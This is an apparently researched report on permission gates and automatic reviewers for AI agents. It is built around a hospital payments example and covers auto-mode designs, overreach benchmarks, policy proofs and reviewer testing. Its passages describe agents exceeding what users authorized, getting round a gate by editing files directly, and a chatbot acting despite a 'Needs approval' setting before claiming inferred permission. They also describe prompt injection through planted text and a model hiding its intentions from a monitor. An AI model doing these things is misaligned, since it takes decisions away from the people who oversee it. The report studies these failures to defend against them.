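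Fatigue lowers these limits during the day. A $10,000 payment requires a catch rate of 60 percent. Suppose the finance officer starts at 75.8 percent and loses about 70 percent of that rate over 50 requests, as Anthropic's testers did. If the decline is steady, she falls below 60 percent after about 15 requests. After 50, she catches about 22 percent. With the plain description, she starts at 45 percent, already below the required rate, so a shorter queue wouldn't be enough.

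The figure of 15 is only a starting point. Nobody has measured how fatigue affects people using a screen like the linked one, and attention may not decline steadily. A break might restore the officer's attention, or she might start the next day already tired of the requests. A request that requires a phone call also takes far more effort than one she can answer in half a minute.

If more requests arrive than the reviewer can read carefully, the gate should send the rest to a colleague with the same authority or hold them until the next day. It shouldn't let requests through just because the queue is full, since a forger could fill the queue on purpose.

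The hospital can also reduce the number of requests by turning repeated decisions into rules. Yan suggests that after a user approves several requests for the same recipient, the software could propose a rule for that recipient and ask the user to confirm it. But Salerno and colleagues warn that people may have approved the earlier requests out of habit, fatigue or time pressure. The finance officer may have approved twenty payments to the glove supplier without wanting the twenty-first to go through automatically. If the software proposes a rule, it should show her the amount, the account and an expiry date, and she should decide on it separately from the day's requests.

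## Letting a model decide in a person's place

Standing rules can handle repeated decisions, but an agent also makes requests that nobody foresaw. An automatic reviewer can answer those without interrupting anyone. In the experiment with 1,053 testers, Anthropic's reviewer stopped 89 percent of the dangerous commands, far more than the testers did. But those commands were dangerous whatever the user had asked for. A reviewer has a harder time judging an action that looks ordinary and is wrong only because nobody permitted it.

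### How auto mode handles a tool call

The reviewer is part of Claude Code's auto mode. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the path of each tool call:

1. Calls that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, run at once. So do calls that match a narrow rule the user has written. Auto mode ignores broad rules, such as one that allows every Python program, because nearly any command could use them to skip the review.
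2. Edits to files inside the project also run without review, because programmers can inspect and undo them with version control, which keeps earlier versions of the files.
3. Everything else goes to a quick filter, including commands, web requests and calls to outside services. A model answers only yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt.
4. If the filter flags a call, the model looks at the same material again and reasons about it before deciding.
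5. If the model blocks the call, the agent receives the reason and has to find a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the decision returns to a person. If the agent is running where it can't ask anyone, the software shuts it down.

The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tool results. The agent therefore can't persuade the reviewer to allow an action, and instructions planted in a web page don't reach the reviewer directly. A separate check scans tool results for planted instructions and warns the agent about them.

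Suppose the hospital's purchasing agent had a reviewer like this. The clerk asks the agent to pay Tuesday's invoices, and the agent reads the forged letter and tries to change the glove supplier's bank details. The reviewer sees only the clerk's request and the attempted change. They don't match, so it should block the change. But if the finance officer had written "The glove supplier is switching banks, please update its details", the change would match her request. The reviewer couldn't tell whether the new account number came from the supplier or a forger, because it never sees the letter. Anthropic accepts this limitation in return for protection against planted text.

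The reviewer is instructed to treat everything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. "Can we fix this?" counts as a question, so it doesn't authorize a fix. More than twenty default rules describe what to block, such as destroying data, disabling security logs or using a password the agent happened to find. An organization can add its own rules and list the systems it trusts. The reviewer should never approve certain actions, such as sending secrets to an outside address, even if the user asks for them. Anthropic says the user has to leave auto mode or run the command herself to do these things.

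Sub-agents need extra checks. A sub-agent's instructions come from the first agent but appear where the user's messages would normally be, so whatever the first agent asks for looks authorized. Auto mode therefore reviews the task when the first agent hands it over, and reviews the sub-agent's actions before the results go back to the first agent.

### Mistaking a remark for permission

In March 2026, Anthropic tested the whole process on 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its own employees and on 52 real cases of overreach. The process blocked 0.4 percent of the ordinary calls and missed 17 percent of the overreach.

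The quick filter alone would have missed 6.6 percent of the overreach and blocked 8.5 percent of the ordinary calls. The slower review removes most of the unnecessary blocks but lets more overreach through. A hospital could choose differently for payments, since wrongly blocking a payment may cost a late fee, while allowing an unauthorized one may cost the whole amount.

The 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the test leaves out overreach that nobody noticed. It also has too few cases to estimate a rate precisely.

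In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the action as dangerous but accepted a loosely related remark as consent. For example, a user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR", a proposed change to shared code, and the agent tried to overwrite the code's shared history, which the user had never mentioned. In other cases, the reviewer treated the user's approval of an earlier, similar action as permission for the new one. Anthropic tried to correct this by rewording the reviewer's instructions, but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

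The hospital's finance officer might write "Please sort out the glove supplier's failed payment" without mentioning the account number. If the agent responds by replacing that number, a reviewer could recognize the change as risky and still allow it because it would achieve the result she asked for.

### Vague requests and hidden effects

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode on deliberately vague requests. Their benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 prompts about routine maintenance, such as cancelling jobs on a shared computer or deleting old files. A typical prompt is "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812", on a system where other people's jobs have similar names. The prompts differ in how clearly they name the target, how many things they might cover, and whether a mistake would affect an important system. For each prompt, fixed rules determined which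 targets the user had authorized.

The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them went beyond what the user had authorized. Auto mode missed 115 of those 142, or 81.0 percent. Of the 115, 51 were edits to files inside the project, which auto mode doesn't review. It reviewed 91 of the unauthorized actions and still missed 64 of them, or 70.3 percent. It also blocked 22 of the 69 acceptable actions it reviewed.

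Ji and colleagues say that these rates aren't comparable with Anthropic's 17 percent, because they deliberately placed authorized and unauthorized targets side by side. A model judged which actions were unauthorized, and a person who checked 50 of its judgments agreed with 44. The test also predates improvements that Anthropic announced in August. Even so, the test covers situations that auto mode is meant to handle. Anthropic gives "clean up old branches" and "cancel my job" as examples of requests where auto mode would block an agent that interpreted them too broadly. In AmPermBench, auto mode missed 17 of 22 unauthorized actions in the branch tasks and 17 of 32 in the job tasks.

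The unreviewed edits show how an agent can get around a gate without trying to. When the agent couldn't find the usual command, it sometimes directly edited the data file that the command would have changed. Version control makes such edits easy to undo in program code, but not always in a file that controls live operations. If the hospital's supplier register were a file the agent could edit, reviewing its use of the "change bank details" tool wouldn't stop it from changing those details.

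A reviewer can't resolve an ambiguous request by itself, because the user hasn't said what she means. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), a study of Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode, found that unclear targets were the main reason agents acted on the wrong thing. If the agent asks the user "Which of these two jobs is yours?", both the agent and the reviewer can use her answer to identify the right job.

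Some harmful actions are hard to judge because the call doesn't show what it will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a command that clears out old build files. In one project it deletes only temporary files, but in another the project's settings make the same command delete the source code.

Caper, a system by Wu, Chen and colleagues, first runs the command in an isolated copy of the project and records its effects. A model compares those effects with the user's task. If the model approves, Caper keeps the result; otherwise, Caper restores the earlier state. In tests with harmful behavior hidden inside ordinary tools, 7.8 percent of tasks ended in harm with Caper, compared with at least 35.3 percent with each of six existing systems. Caper also blocked only 1.0 percent of matching tasks in which the tool was harmless. One of the six systems was Anthropic's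 auto mode, but the researchers ran it with an OpenAI model as the reviewer, so the comparison tests auto mode's design more than the product itself.

Caper can undo only what happens inside the copy, so it cuts off the network during the trial run. The hospital could try out a change to the supplier register this way, but not a bank transfer, because that would move money outside the copy.

### Flagged sessions and staged attacks

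Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, to see how auto mode performs in everyday use. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting records from a live database, appeared in 2.4 percent of the flagged sessions that used auto mode and 6.3 percent of those that used manual approval.

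These are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't give the risk of an ordinary session. Suppose the safety systems flag 1,000 of every 100,000 auto mode sessions but only 300 of every 100,000 manual ones. Auto mode would then have 24 sessions with serious unrequested harm per 100,000 and manual approval about 19, so manual approval would be slightly safer. Anthropic didn't publish the actual flagging rates needed to compare the two modes.

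Users also chose their own mode instead of being assigned one at random. People who choose auto mode may be more experienced, which would make the mode look safer than it is. They may also give the agent longer and harder tasks, which would make the mode look more dangerous than it is.

A more specific problem is that the grader is a model. If it makes the reviewer's typical mistake of taking a loose remark as a request, it will fail to count the harm that the reviewer let through. Having people grade a sample of the sessions, without knowing which mode each one used, would show how much this matters.

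Anthropic also paid outside firms to attack the system. After Anthropic strengthened the reviewer against attacks from Apollo Research, an AI safety company, the share of attacks that the reviewer missed fell from 12 to 7 percent. Trajectory Labs tested three Claude models in auto mode with planted instructions, and none of its 720 attempts succeeded. This result gives little evidence of how well the reviewer works, because only 0.09 percent of the attacks succeeded even when Claude models ran without it.

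### A default for most users, and a narrower alternative

Anthropic released auto mode as a preview for teams. Its announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, warned that the reviewer might allow risky actions when the user's intent is ambiguous, and recommended isolated environments. On August 14, 2026, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), version 2.1.283 extended this to every plan for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor. In October, Anthropic announced the same default for most of its Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans, but the results it published in August cover only Claude Code.

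In April 2026, OpenAI released a similar feature, Auto-review, for its coding agent Codex. Whatever the sandbox permits runs without review, and a model reviews only the agent's requests to go beyond it, for instance to reach a blocked website.

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. The sandbox handled 9,280, and the reviewer approved 713 of the other 720. After four of the seven refusals, the agent found a safer way, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. With manual approval, the user would have faced 720 requests instead of three.

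| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Runs without review | Read-only calls and edits inside the project | Actions that the sandbox permits |
| What the reviewer receives | The user's messages and the tool calls | These, plus the agent's visible messages and its tools' results |
| When it stops the agent | After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session | After three refusals in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews |
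| Overreach missed in the developer's own test | 17% of 52 real cases | 9.7% of synthetic cases |

The last row doesn't show which reviewer is better, because the two companies used different cases. The reviewers also receive different information, which involves a trade-off. The Codex reviewer could read the letter to the hospital and notice that it came from an unfamiliar address, but the letter's text could also mislead the reviewer.

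Trębacz and colleagues found cases where attackers could trick Auto-review into approving commands. They also warn that a model hiding its intentions could write a harmless-looking request or do its damage inside the sandbox, where nobody reviews it. The hospital would therefore have to put the payment tool outside the sandbox for the reviewer to see a wrong payment.

### Predicting the person's own answer

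Auto mode and Auto-review apply a policy and look for signs that the user authorized the action. Another kind of reviewer predicts how the individual user would answer. Wu, Yang and colleagues built one for requests to share personal data (*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, 2025).

In one study, 205 people imagined training a personal assistant. Each person answered questions such as whether a travel tool may have their passport number, with four choices: always share, share but ask next time, don't share but ask next time, and never share. The study's predictor gives a language model the person's earlier answers, age group and attitude to privacy. It adds likely answers based on people who had decided similarly.

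The predictions were right 85.1 percent of the time. People had agreed to share in 5,244 of the 7,563 decisions in the test, so a program that approved every request would have been right 69.3 percent of the time. With no earlier answers from the person, the predictor was right 66.9 percent of the time, slightly worse than approving everything. It granted 15.2 percent of the requests that people had refused.

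When the predictor answered only the requests it was confident about, its accuracy rose to 94.4 percent, but it answered just 25.9 percent of them all. Out of 1,000 requests, it would answer 259 and get about 15 wrong. The other 741 would go to the person, as Wu, Yang and colleagues recommend for uncertain cases. Someone who receives hundreds of requests a day may still have too many to answer.

Accuracy was lowest for some of the most sensitive data. It was 59.1 percent for payment details, mostly because the predictor refused requests that people would have granted. Those mistakes are safer than wrongful grants, but they leave the agent unable to pay. The study used imagined situations and covered only data sharing, so it doesn't show whether anyone could predict a finance officer's decisions about payments.

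The test also left out every answer that included "ask next time", because such an answer doesn't settle future requests. On average, people gave those answers more than half the time. The accuracy figures therefore cover only the cases where people were willing to decide once and for all.

Even a model that predicted people's decisions perfectly would repeat their mistakes. When the assistant presented unnecessary data as necessary, participants agreed to share it 78.2 percent of the time. A model trained on the decisions of the hospital's finance officer would learn from the requests she clicks through when tired as well as those she reads. If she approves most forged requests, a model that predicts her accurately will also approve most of them.

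### Whether inferred permission is consent

Trębacz and colleagues argue for automatic review by pointing to users who switch prompts off or approve commands without understanding them. For these users, a reviewer that misses one in six cases of overreach is a large improvement. Anthropic makes the same comparison but adds that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who reads every request carefully.

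The opposing argument is that a model's guess about what someone permitted, however accurate, isn't that person's permission. *DelegationBench* (2026), a test of when agents should ask before acting, treats the need for permission as a separate reason to ask that can arise even when every fact is known. The hospital's agent may have information showing that an implant maker needs a patient's scan and that nearly all patients agree to send theirs, but it still doesn't have this patient's agreement.

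Inferred permission can also hide who made a decision. When Michael and Roesner asked the Claude chatbot why it had created an email draft despite the "Needs approval" setting, it claimed to have inferred permission from their prompt. A model's account of its own behavior is weak evidence of what the software did, but the request itself was labeled as needing no approval. The user had chosen to make the decision herself, but the system made it without telling her. Michael and Roesner object that such settings create the appearance of control while reducing actual control.

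This objection is weaker against auto mode and Auto-review, which have visible names and can be turned off. When Michael and Roesner tested Codex, Auto-review was off until the user turned it on. Someone who knowingly turns it on has decided to let a model answer for her, much as she might set a standing rule. But when a mode is on by default, many people never look at the setting. They may be safer with auto mode than with prompts they don't read, but that doesn't mean they chose it.

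Whether a hospital can let a model decide depends on whose permission is needed. The hospital owns its money, so it can let a model release certain payments, though it remains responsible for the result. The log should name the automatic reviewer and the rule it applied, not the finance officer. But the hospital can't give away a patient's right to decide about her own records. A model may check whether her consent covers a disclosure and refuse if it doesn't, but it must not infer from "I'd like the operation soon" that she would agree.

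### Decisions to keep with a person

Anthropic doesn't recommend auto mode for everything. In the August post announcing the new default, it advised users to keep reviewing Claude's actions themselves when Claude makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the live systems a business runs on, such as the hospital's payment system).

A reviewer's miss rate varies with the type of request, which greatly changes the size of payment it could handle by itself under the hospital's ceiling on expected losses. If one payment in 200 is harmful and the ceiling is $20 per payment, a reviewer that misses 17 percent of harmful payments could handle payments of up to about $23,500. If it misses 81 percent, as in AmPermBench, the limit is about $4,900. Both rates come from software work, so the hospital can't use them to predict how the reviewer would handle invoices.

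Until it knows, the hospital can let the reviewer refuse any action but approve only small payments to registered accounts. The people named in the hospital's policy would still have to approve requests involving bank details, medication orders or disclosures of patient data. The reviewer would check those requests first and stop the clearly wrong ones, leaving the finance officer fewer to read.

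The reviewer model will sometimes refuse a good request, and someone must be able to correct that without switching the reviewer off. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a narrow override in Codex. The user picks the refused action from a list and approves one retry of exactly that action. The reviewer takes this approval into account but can refuse again if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of refusal. At the hospital, the finance officer could use this override to release a late payment to the glove supplier, but not to skip the phone call about a new account number.

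## Testing a gate before relying on it

The hospital now has written rules, a proxy to enforce them, and people and a model to answer requests. Any of these can fail while the others work. For example, if the rule for large payments has a gap, even a proxy that works perfectly will enforce the flawed rule. The hospital therefore needs a separate test for each of four questions.

| Question | Test | Example of a failure |
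|---|---|---|
| Do the rules say what the hospital meant? | Prove properties of the rules | An exception for urgent payments covers every payment at night |
| Does the software enforce them? | Try forbidden calls by every route | A call reaches the payment system without passing the proxy |
| Do the reviewers catch harm? | Plant harmful requests among real ones | The finance officer approves a forged account number |
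| Does useful work still get done? | Compare finished tasks with and without the gate | The gate blocks so many payments that staff switch it off |

### Proving what the rules allow

A tester can try a $12,400 payment and a $60,000 payment, but not every combination of amount, supplier and hour. A proof can cover all of them if the rule language is simple enough to translate into logic. *Cedar* (2024) introduced a language designed for such proofs, which AWS has released as open source.

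Cedar allows a request if at least one permit rule matches and no forbid rule does. It has no "ask" answer, so the hospital has to treat approval as a fact about the request. The gate first submits a payment as unapproved. If Cedar denies the payment but would allow it with approval, the gate sends it to the finance officer for approval.

Suppose an administrator writes these two rules:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"pay", resource)
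when { resource.registered };

forbid (principal, action == Action::"pay", resource)
when { context.amount > 10000 && !context.approved
       && context.officeHours };
```

The first rule lets the agent pay any supplier on the register. The second forbids unapproved payments above $10,000, but only during office hours, because the administrator doesn't want urgent payments to wait until morning. The hospital wants to know whether a payment above $10,000 can ever go out without approval.

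Let r mean that the supplier is on the register, a the amount, f that the finance officer has approved, and h that it is office hours. With ∧ for "and" and ¬ for "not", the rules allow a payment when

**r ∧ ¬(a > 10,000 ∧ ¬f ∧ h).**

The hospital's requirement fails if the rules allow a payment for which

**a > 10,000 ∧ ¬f.**

An SMT solver, the kind of program Progent uses to compare policies, looks for values that satisfy both lines. The second line makes the first two conditions inside the brackets true, so the rules can allow the payment only if h is false. The solver might return a counterexample in which a registered supplier is paid $10,001 outside office hours without approval. From this, the administrator can see that the exception applies to all large payments at night, urgent or not.

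If he deletes the condition about office hours, the first line becomes r ∧ ¬(a > 10,000 ∧ ¬f), which excludes exactly what the second line requires. The solver then finds that no request satisfies both, which proves that these rules never allow an unapproved payment above $10,000, whatever the supplier or the hour.

The hospital also wants to be sure that a riskier setting never gets a weaker gate. For the same payment with the same approvals, this means

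**allowed in the riskier setting → allowed in the safer setting.**

To check whether the rules are looser at night, the hospital makes two copies of them, one fixed to office hours and one to the rest of the day. The solver looks for a payment that the night copy allows and the day copy denies. It finds the same $10,001 payment when the rules include the administrator's exception, but the two copies allow the same payments once the hospital removes that exception. The hospital can run the same comparison for an account that changed last week and one that didn't.

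*AutoCedar* (2026) also compares policies in this way. It points out that people can write many requirements as Cedar policies, so the solver can check whether the real policy ever allows a request that the requirement does not.

Comparison is also useful when somebody edits a rule. The tool described in AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* compares the new rules with the old ones and reports whether they are equivalent, more permissive, less permissive, or incomparable, meaning that each version allows something the other doesn't. In AWS's example, a developer splits one rule of a photo-sharing app into three to make it easier to read. The new rule against opening private files also locks owners out of their own private photos, and the tool reports the change as less permissive. The hospital could require the finance officer's signature whenever the tool reports a change to the payment rules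 as more permissive or incomparable.

A proof shows only that the rules meet the stated requirement. The corrected rules still let the agent pay one supplier $8,000 five times, because the requirement covers only single payments. Cedar doesn't keep a running total, so other software has to supply one with each request.

People therefore need to review the requirements, especially if a model writes the rules. In *AutoCedar*, the requirements come from reviewed documents and are fixed before the model starts writing, so the model can't adjust them to suit its rules. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) describes a system in which a model turns an agent's instructions into Cedar rules. Ordinary software checks the rules for syntax errors and contradictions, and a separate step checks whether they reflect the original instructions. The hospital would need both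 checks, because a rule that permits every payment contains no contradiction and could pass the first.

### Code that no proof covers

A proof about rules applies to a running system only if the software reads the rules correctly, receives true facts and controls every route to the payment system. In *How We Built Cedar*, Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024) explain which parts of Cedar's own software the proofs cover. They wrote a short model of Cedar in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and proved, among other things, that a matching forbid rule always overrides any permit rule. The program that customers run is written in a different language and has no such proof. Instead, AWS tests it daily on millions of random inputs and compares its answers with the model's.

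Work on the proofs exposed four bugs, and random testing exposed 21 more. Six of the 21 came from a test of the code that reads and prints rules, which the Lean model leaves out.

Cedar also ignores any rule that causes an error. This is safe for a permit rule, because Cedar denies by default, but not for a forbid rule. If the hospital's proxy omits whether the finance officer has approved a $60,000 payment, Cedar can't evaluate the forbid rule, ignores it, and allows the payment under the permit rule. A validator can rule out such errors by checking the rules against a description of the facts that each request contains. This works only for requests that match the description, so the proxy has to reject all others.

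Michael and Roesner surveyed 21 systems and found none whose enforcement code had been verified. Two had formal analyses of their architecture, but not of the code that implements it. Michael and Roesner argue that verifying enforcement code is worth the effort because it is a small part of an agent, and proving it correct would protect users even if the rest misbehaves.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that FAVA's guarantee applies only after a model has translated text into FAVA's graph. The guarantee also assumes that the systems behind the gateway never do more than the gateway allowed.

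Without a proof that its gate works, the hospital has to test the gate by attacking it. Testers should attempt forbidden payments through the payment tool, the command line and a sub-agent, and with an expired credential. They should switch off the approval service and confirm that payments stop. They should also approve a payment, then change the supplier's account and confirm that the gate blocks the payment.

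The last of these tests reflects a known weakness. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) lists fixed software flaws in which the software did something the approval didn't cover. In five of them, something changed between approval and execution. The paper's own tests include changes made after a preliminary check and just before the final call.

### Planting harmful requests

The hospital can't learn its finance officer's catch rate from real fraud. It receives two requests a week to change bank details, and one in 50 is forged. That is two forgeries a year, so collecting 300 would take 150 years, and the hospital may never discover the ones she approves.

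Testers can instead plant requests, which means putting harmful requests of their own into the reviewer's normal queue. Anthropic did this once per session in its coding experiment, and Yan scripted seven cases of overreach among 18 actions. At the hospital, it could work like this:

1. A tester copies a genuine request and changes only the fact that makes it harmful, such as the account number.
2. The gate and the payment system both receive a hidden mark that stops them from executing the request, whatever the officer answers.
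3. The tester varies the time of day and sometimes places the request at the end of a long queue, since attention declines over a session.
4. The software records her answer, the time she took, and how many requests she had already answered.
5. She learns the result at once, before she phones a supplier or reports a fraud that didn't happen.

Planted requests have to be rare. If half the queue is harmful, as in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people have reason to be more suspicious than they would be at work. The hospital should also tell staff that it plants requests, without saying which ones. This may make the finance officer more careful, in which case the measured rate applies only while the hospital keeps planting requests.

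The test must also count the good requests she refuses. The hospital can get this number from the real requests she has handled, once someone has checked which refusals were mistaken.

### How many trials are enough

Suppose a reviewer misses a share m of harmful requests. If the trials are independent, the chance that she misses none in n trials is (1 − m)ⁿ. A 95 percent upper limit is the value of m at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

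**(1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05, so m is about 3/n.**

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. To claim that a reviewer misses fewer than 1 percent of forgeries, a tester therefore needs about 300 trials without a miss.

| Misses | Trials | 95% upper limit on the miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | About 10% |
| 0 | 100 | About 3% |
| 0 | 300 | About 1% |
| 1 | 300 | About 1.6% |
| 0 | 3,000 | About 0.1% |

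The stricter gate for a $40,000 payment has to catch 90 percent of harmful requests. Thirty trials without a miss would be enough to show this, but a gate that catches 95 percent would have only a 21 percent chance of passing (0.95³⁰). With 200 trials, the hospital could accept up to 12 misses and still rule out a miss rate of 10 percent or more, and the same gate would pass about four times in five. At two planted requests a week, however, 200 trials would take almost two years, so the hospital may have to run some of them in special sessions, even though people behave differently there.

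A small sample also leaves the true miss rate uncertain when the gate misses some cases. Anthropic's automatic reviewer missed nine of 52 real cases of overreach, which is consistent with a true miss rate anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. Under the hospital's $20 ceiling, if one payment in 200 is harmful, the reviewer could handle payments of up to $44,000 at the lower rate but only $13,000 at the higher one.

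These calculations assume that the trials are independent. Three hundred copies of one forged letter with different supplier names are closer to a single trial, because a reviewer who misses the forgery once will probably miss it again.

A low miss rate on common cases is also weak evidence about rare ones. Suppose the hospital tests a reviewer on 990 duplicate invoices and ten forged changes of bank details. If the reviewer stops every duplicate and misses every forgery, its overall miss rate is 1 percent. Even if it caught all ten forgeries, the upper limit on its miss rate for forgeries would be about 26 percent (the 3/n rule is less exact for such small samples). The hospital needs enough trials for each kind of high-stakes action, and adding easier cases can't make up for a shortage.

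Anthropic's results also differ by type of case. Besides the 52 real cases of overreach, the company tested its reviewer on 1,000 artificial attempts to send confidential data to outsiders. The reviewer missed 5.7 percent of the artificial attempts, a third of its miss rate on the real cases. The larger sample makes the 5.7 percent figure more precise, but that figure doesn't measure how often the reviewer misses real overreach.

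### Whether useful work still gets done

A single accuracy score can hide the fact that a gate blocks nearly everything. Zhang and colleagues compared FAVA with a filter that looks for suspicious text patterns. The filter blocked all 359 tasks in one set, including the 56 acceptable ones. It still got 84.4 percent of its decisions right because the other 303 tasks were harmful. FAVA allowed two of the 56 acceptable tasks and got the same score. Either gate would be unusable for a hospital with mostly honest suppliers.

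The hospital should therefore record, for every task, whether the agent finished and whether everything it did was authorized. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* treats these two results separately. An unauthorized payment is not a success even if it settles the bill, and the supplier is still unpaid when an agent stops safely. The paper also has a separate count of tasks that stopped because evidence was missing, which the hospital could use to see when it needs to fix its records rather than its rules.

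The comparison should also include staff time. In Yan's study, standing rules reduced the number of permission prompts from 18.0 to 10.9 per person, but the total time wasn't reliably lower once Yan included the time people spent setting the rules.

Natalie Grace Brigham, Eugene Bagdasarian, Tadayoshi Kohno and Franziska Roesner built Janus to compare designs for involving users in permission decisions. They used it to evaluate six permission assistants, according to the UW Security and Privacy Research Lab's *Security, Privacy, and Safety for Agentic AI Systems*. The six represent possible designs rather than existing products, and Michael and Roesner say the comparison covers both security and usability.

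One Janus assistant turns a user's single decision into a broader rule. Yan reports that in tests with simulated users, a rule that suited one case did not necessarily fit a later one. For example, the finance officer's approval of a $12,400 glove payment might become "allow payments to this supplier up to $15,000". That rule would be wrong the week after a forger changed the account.

The hospital can test for this by deriving rules from January's approvals and applying them to February's requests. Simulated users make it easy to test several designs in the same situations, but they can't show how soon a real officer stops reading the requests.

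### Replaying the same request

Running the hospital's agent once with broad permissions and once with narrow ones may not show whether narrower permissions help, because a model can make different choices each time. If the agent tries to delete a file in the first run and only reads it in the second, the difference in harm may come from that choice rather than from the permissions.

Hagverdiyev (2026), in *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, avoids this by sending the same request through every gate. The study used 128 invented scenarios involving files, calendars, mail and payments. Five small models, with about 3 to 8 billion parameters, attempted each one ten times. Each attempt had four steps:

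1. The agent receives a task, such as summarizing a file, and reads content with a planted instruction, such as to delete that file.
2. The software records the agent's next request, including the action, the target and the details.
3. It submits this request under four sets of permissions, restoring the simulated system to the same state each time. One set is a broad credential with no limits on action or target. The other three limit the agent to the actions and targets its task needs, and two of those add further security checks.
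4. If a gate refuses, the agent gets one chance to respond.

The models made 2,054 requests that went beyond their tasks. Of these, 1,649 ran with the broad credential, and none ran with any of the three narrow sets. The other 405 failed even with the broad credential, so counting every failed attack as blocked by the gate would have overstated the gate's effect. The gates refused none of the 2,463 permitted requests that the models made after reading the planted text.

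A working gate should produce zero here, as Hagverdiyev says, because a researcher had already written down what each task allowed. The experiment tests enforcement and doesn't show that anyone could write equally good permissions for real work. It also doesn't support an upper bound of 3/2,054, or 0.15 percent, because repeated attempts at one scenario aren't independent. With at most 128 independent scenarios, the upper bound is at least about 2.3 percent.

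With the broad credential, attacks succeeded in 8.9 to 37.8 percent of attempts, depending on the model. Those figures may not hold for larger models. The result for the narrow permissions depends less on the choice of models, because a gate that checks only the action and its target allows or blocks the same requests whichever model makes them.

The study provides less evidence about whether agents did useful work. After a refusal, between 54 and 100 percent of responses were safe, depending on the model, and none was harmful. But an agent that stopped using tools counted as safe, and Hagverdiyev didn't check whether the final answers were correct.

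A smaller test on six AgentDojo tasks did measure whether the agent completed its work. Planted instructions succeeded in 11 of 24 runs with broad permissions and in none of 24 with narrow ones. The agent completed its own task in five of the runs with broad permissions and six of those with narrow ones. Even without an attack, it completed only nine of 24 with each set of permissions, so there were few successful runs that a gate could have disrupted.

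In an earlier trial, the narrow permissions let an agent make the same legitimate payment twice. Each payment was within the agent's task, and the gate kept no record of the first.

Whenever the hospital changes its rules, it can test them by replay. It records a month of tool calls, submits them to the old and new rules in a copy of its systems, and has someone examine each call that the two sets of rules treat differently. Unlike a proof, replay covers only calls that the agent has already made, but it also tests the proxy and the records that supply the proxy's facts. Replay can't show how the agent would respond to a new refusal, so the hospital also needs to run the agent some more under the new rules.

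### What an auditor should ask for

An auditor from outside the hospital needs evidence that she can check without relying on the people who built the gate:

- **Requirements and proofs.** She needs the rules in plain language and in the form that the software enforces, the properties that the hospital has proved, and the assumptions behind each proof.
- **Changes to rules.** Each change should have a date, a reason, the name of the person who approved it, and a comparison of what the old and new rules allow. The record should include temporary exceptions and any period when someone switched the gate off.
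- **Routes around the gate.** The hospital should list every way to reach the payment system, the supplier register and patient records, with the result of a test on each.
- **Logs.** Entries should show the request, the facts and rule version behind the decision, who or what approved it, and what the software executed. *Janus* (2026), an unrelated system with the same name as the framework above, saves a signed record before each action, which an auditor can recheck with only the log and a public key. Its audit confirmed every decision as correct while overlooking an approval that was not tied to the proposal it was meant for. The auditor should therefore match each approval to the action that followed. She should also compare a sample with the original invoices, because the system paid seven requests whose amounts the model had understated.
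- **Reviewer tests.** For each kind of high-stakes action, she should see the number of planted requests, the misses, the upper limit on the miss rate, and the share of good requests refused. The results should separate the start of a session from the end.
- **Useful work.** The hospital should report how many tasks the agent finished with and without the gate, how long requests waited, and how often staff did the work by hand after a refusal.
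- **Withdrawn permission.** A test should show how long the agent could still use a patient's data after she withdrew her consent.
- **Retesting.** If the agent's model changes, proofs about the rules still hold, but the agent may propose different actions, so the hospital has to repeat the tests of reviewers and useful work. A new model in the automatic reviewer needs a new round of planted requests, and so does a redesigned approval screen. A new tool or a change to the proxy calls for new tests of every route. The auditor should compare the dates of these changes with the dates of the tests.

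## Approval beforehand compared with checks afterwards

Even a well-tested gate slows the agent down and lets some harmful actions through. The hospital could instead let the agent act at once and have staff check for mistakes afterwards. Staff would have no approval requests to read, and they could judge what had happened instead of predicting it. But this works only if someone finds a mistake while the hospital can still fix it.

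### Monitoring, audit, reversal and liability

Monitoring software checks the agent's actions as they happen and alerts a person when one looks wrong. For example, a program could compare payments with delivery records and text the finance officer if the hospital has paid for gloves that never arrived.

Quick alerts can change how people behave. *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access* (Jiang, Culbertson and Bai, 2022) describes a medical center whose monitoring system detected 444 employees opening the records of patients they weren't treating. The center emailed 219 of them the same night. Four of those (2 percent) did it again during the seven-month trial, compared with 90 of the 225 (40 percent) who got no email. One of the three authors worked for Protenus, which sells such monitoring. An email won't deter an agent that starts each session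 with no memory of the last, so a hospital would have to change the agent's rules instead.

In an audit, someone reads the log afterwards, often only a sample of it. *SAFEFLOW* (2025), a design for agent systems, gives each action an identifier and records its time, source and destination, and whether it finished. It also tracks which steps depend on which, so the hospital could trace every order that relied on a wrong stock figure. In TechRadar's *Why "I approve" can become the most dangerous button in enterprise AI*, an executive at the networking company Extreme Networks warns that a log of an agent's actions "tells you almost nothing about why" it took them.

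Reversal restores the earlier state or makes up for the action, as when a hospital returns gloves for a refund. Liability makes whoever caused the harm pay for it. The payment can compensate an injured patient but can't undo her injury, so liability also has to give companies a reason to be careful beforehand.

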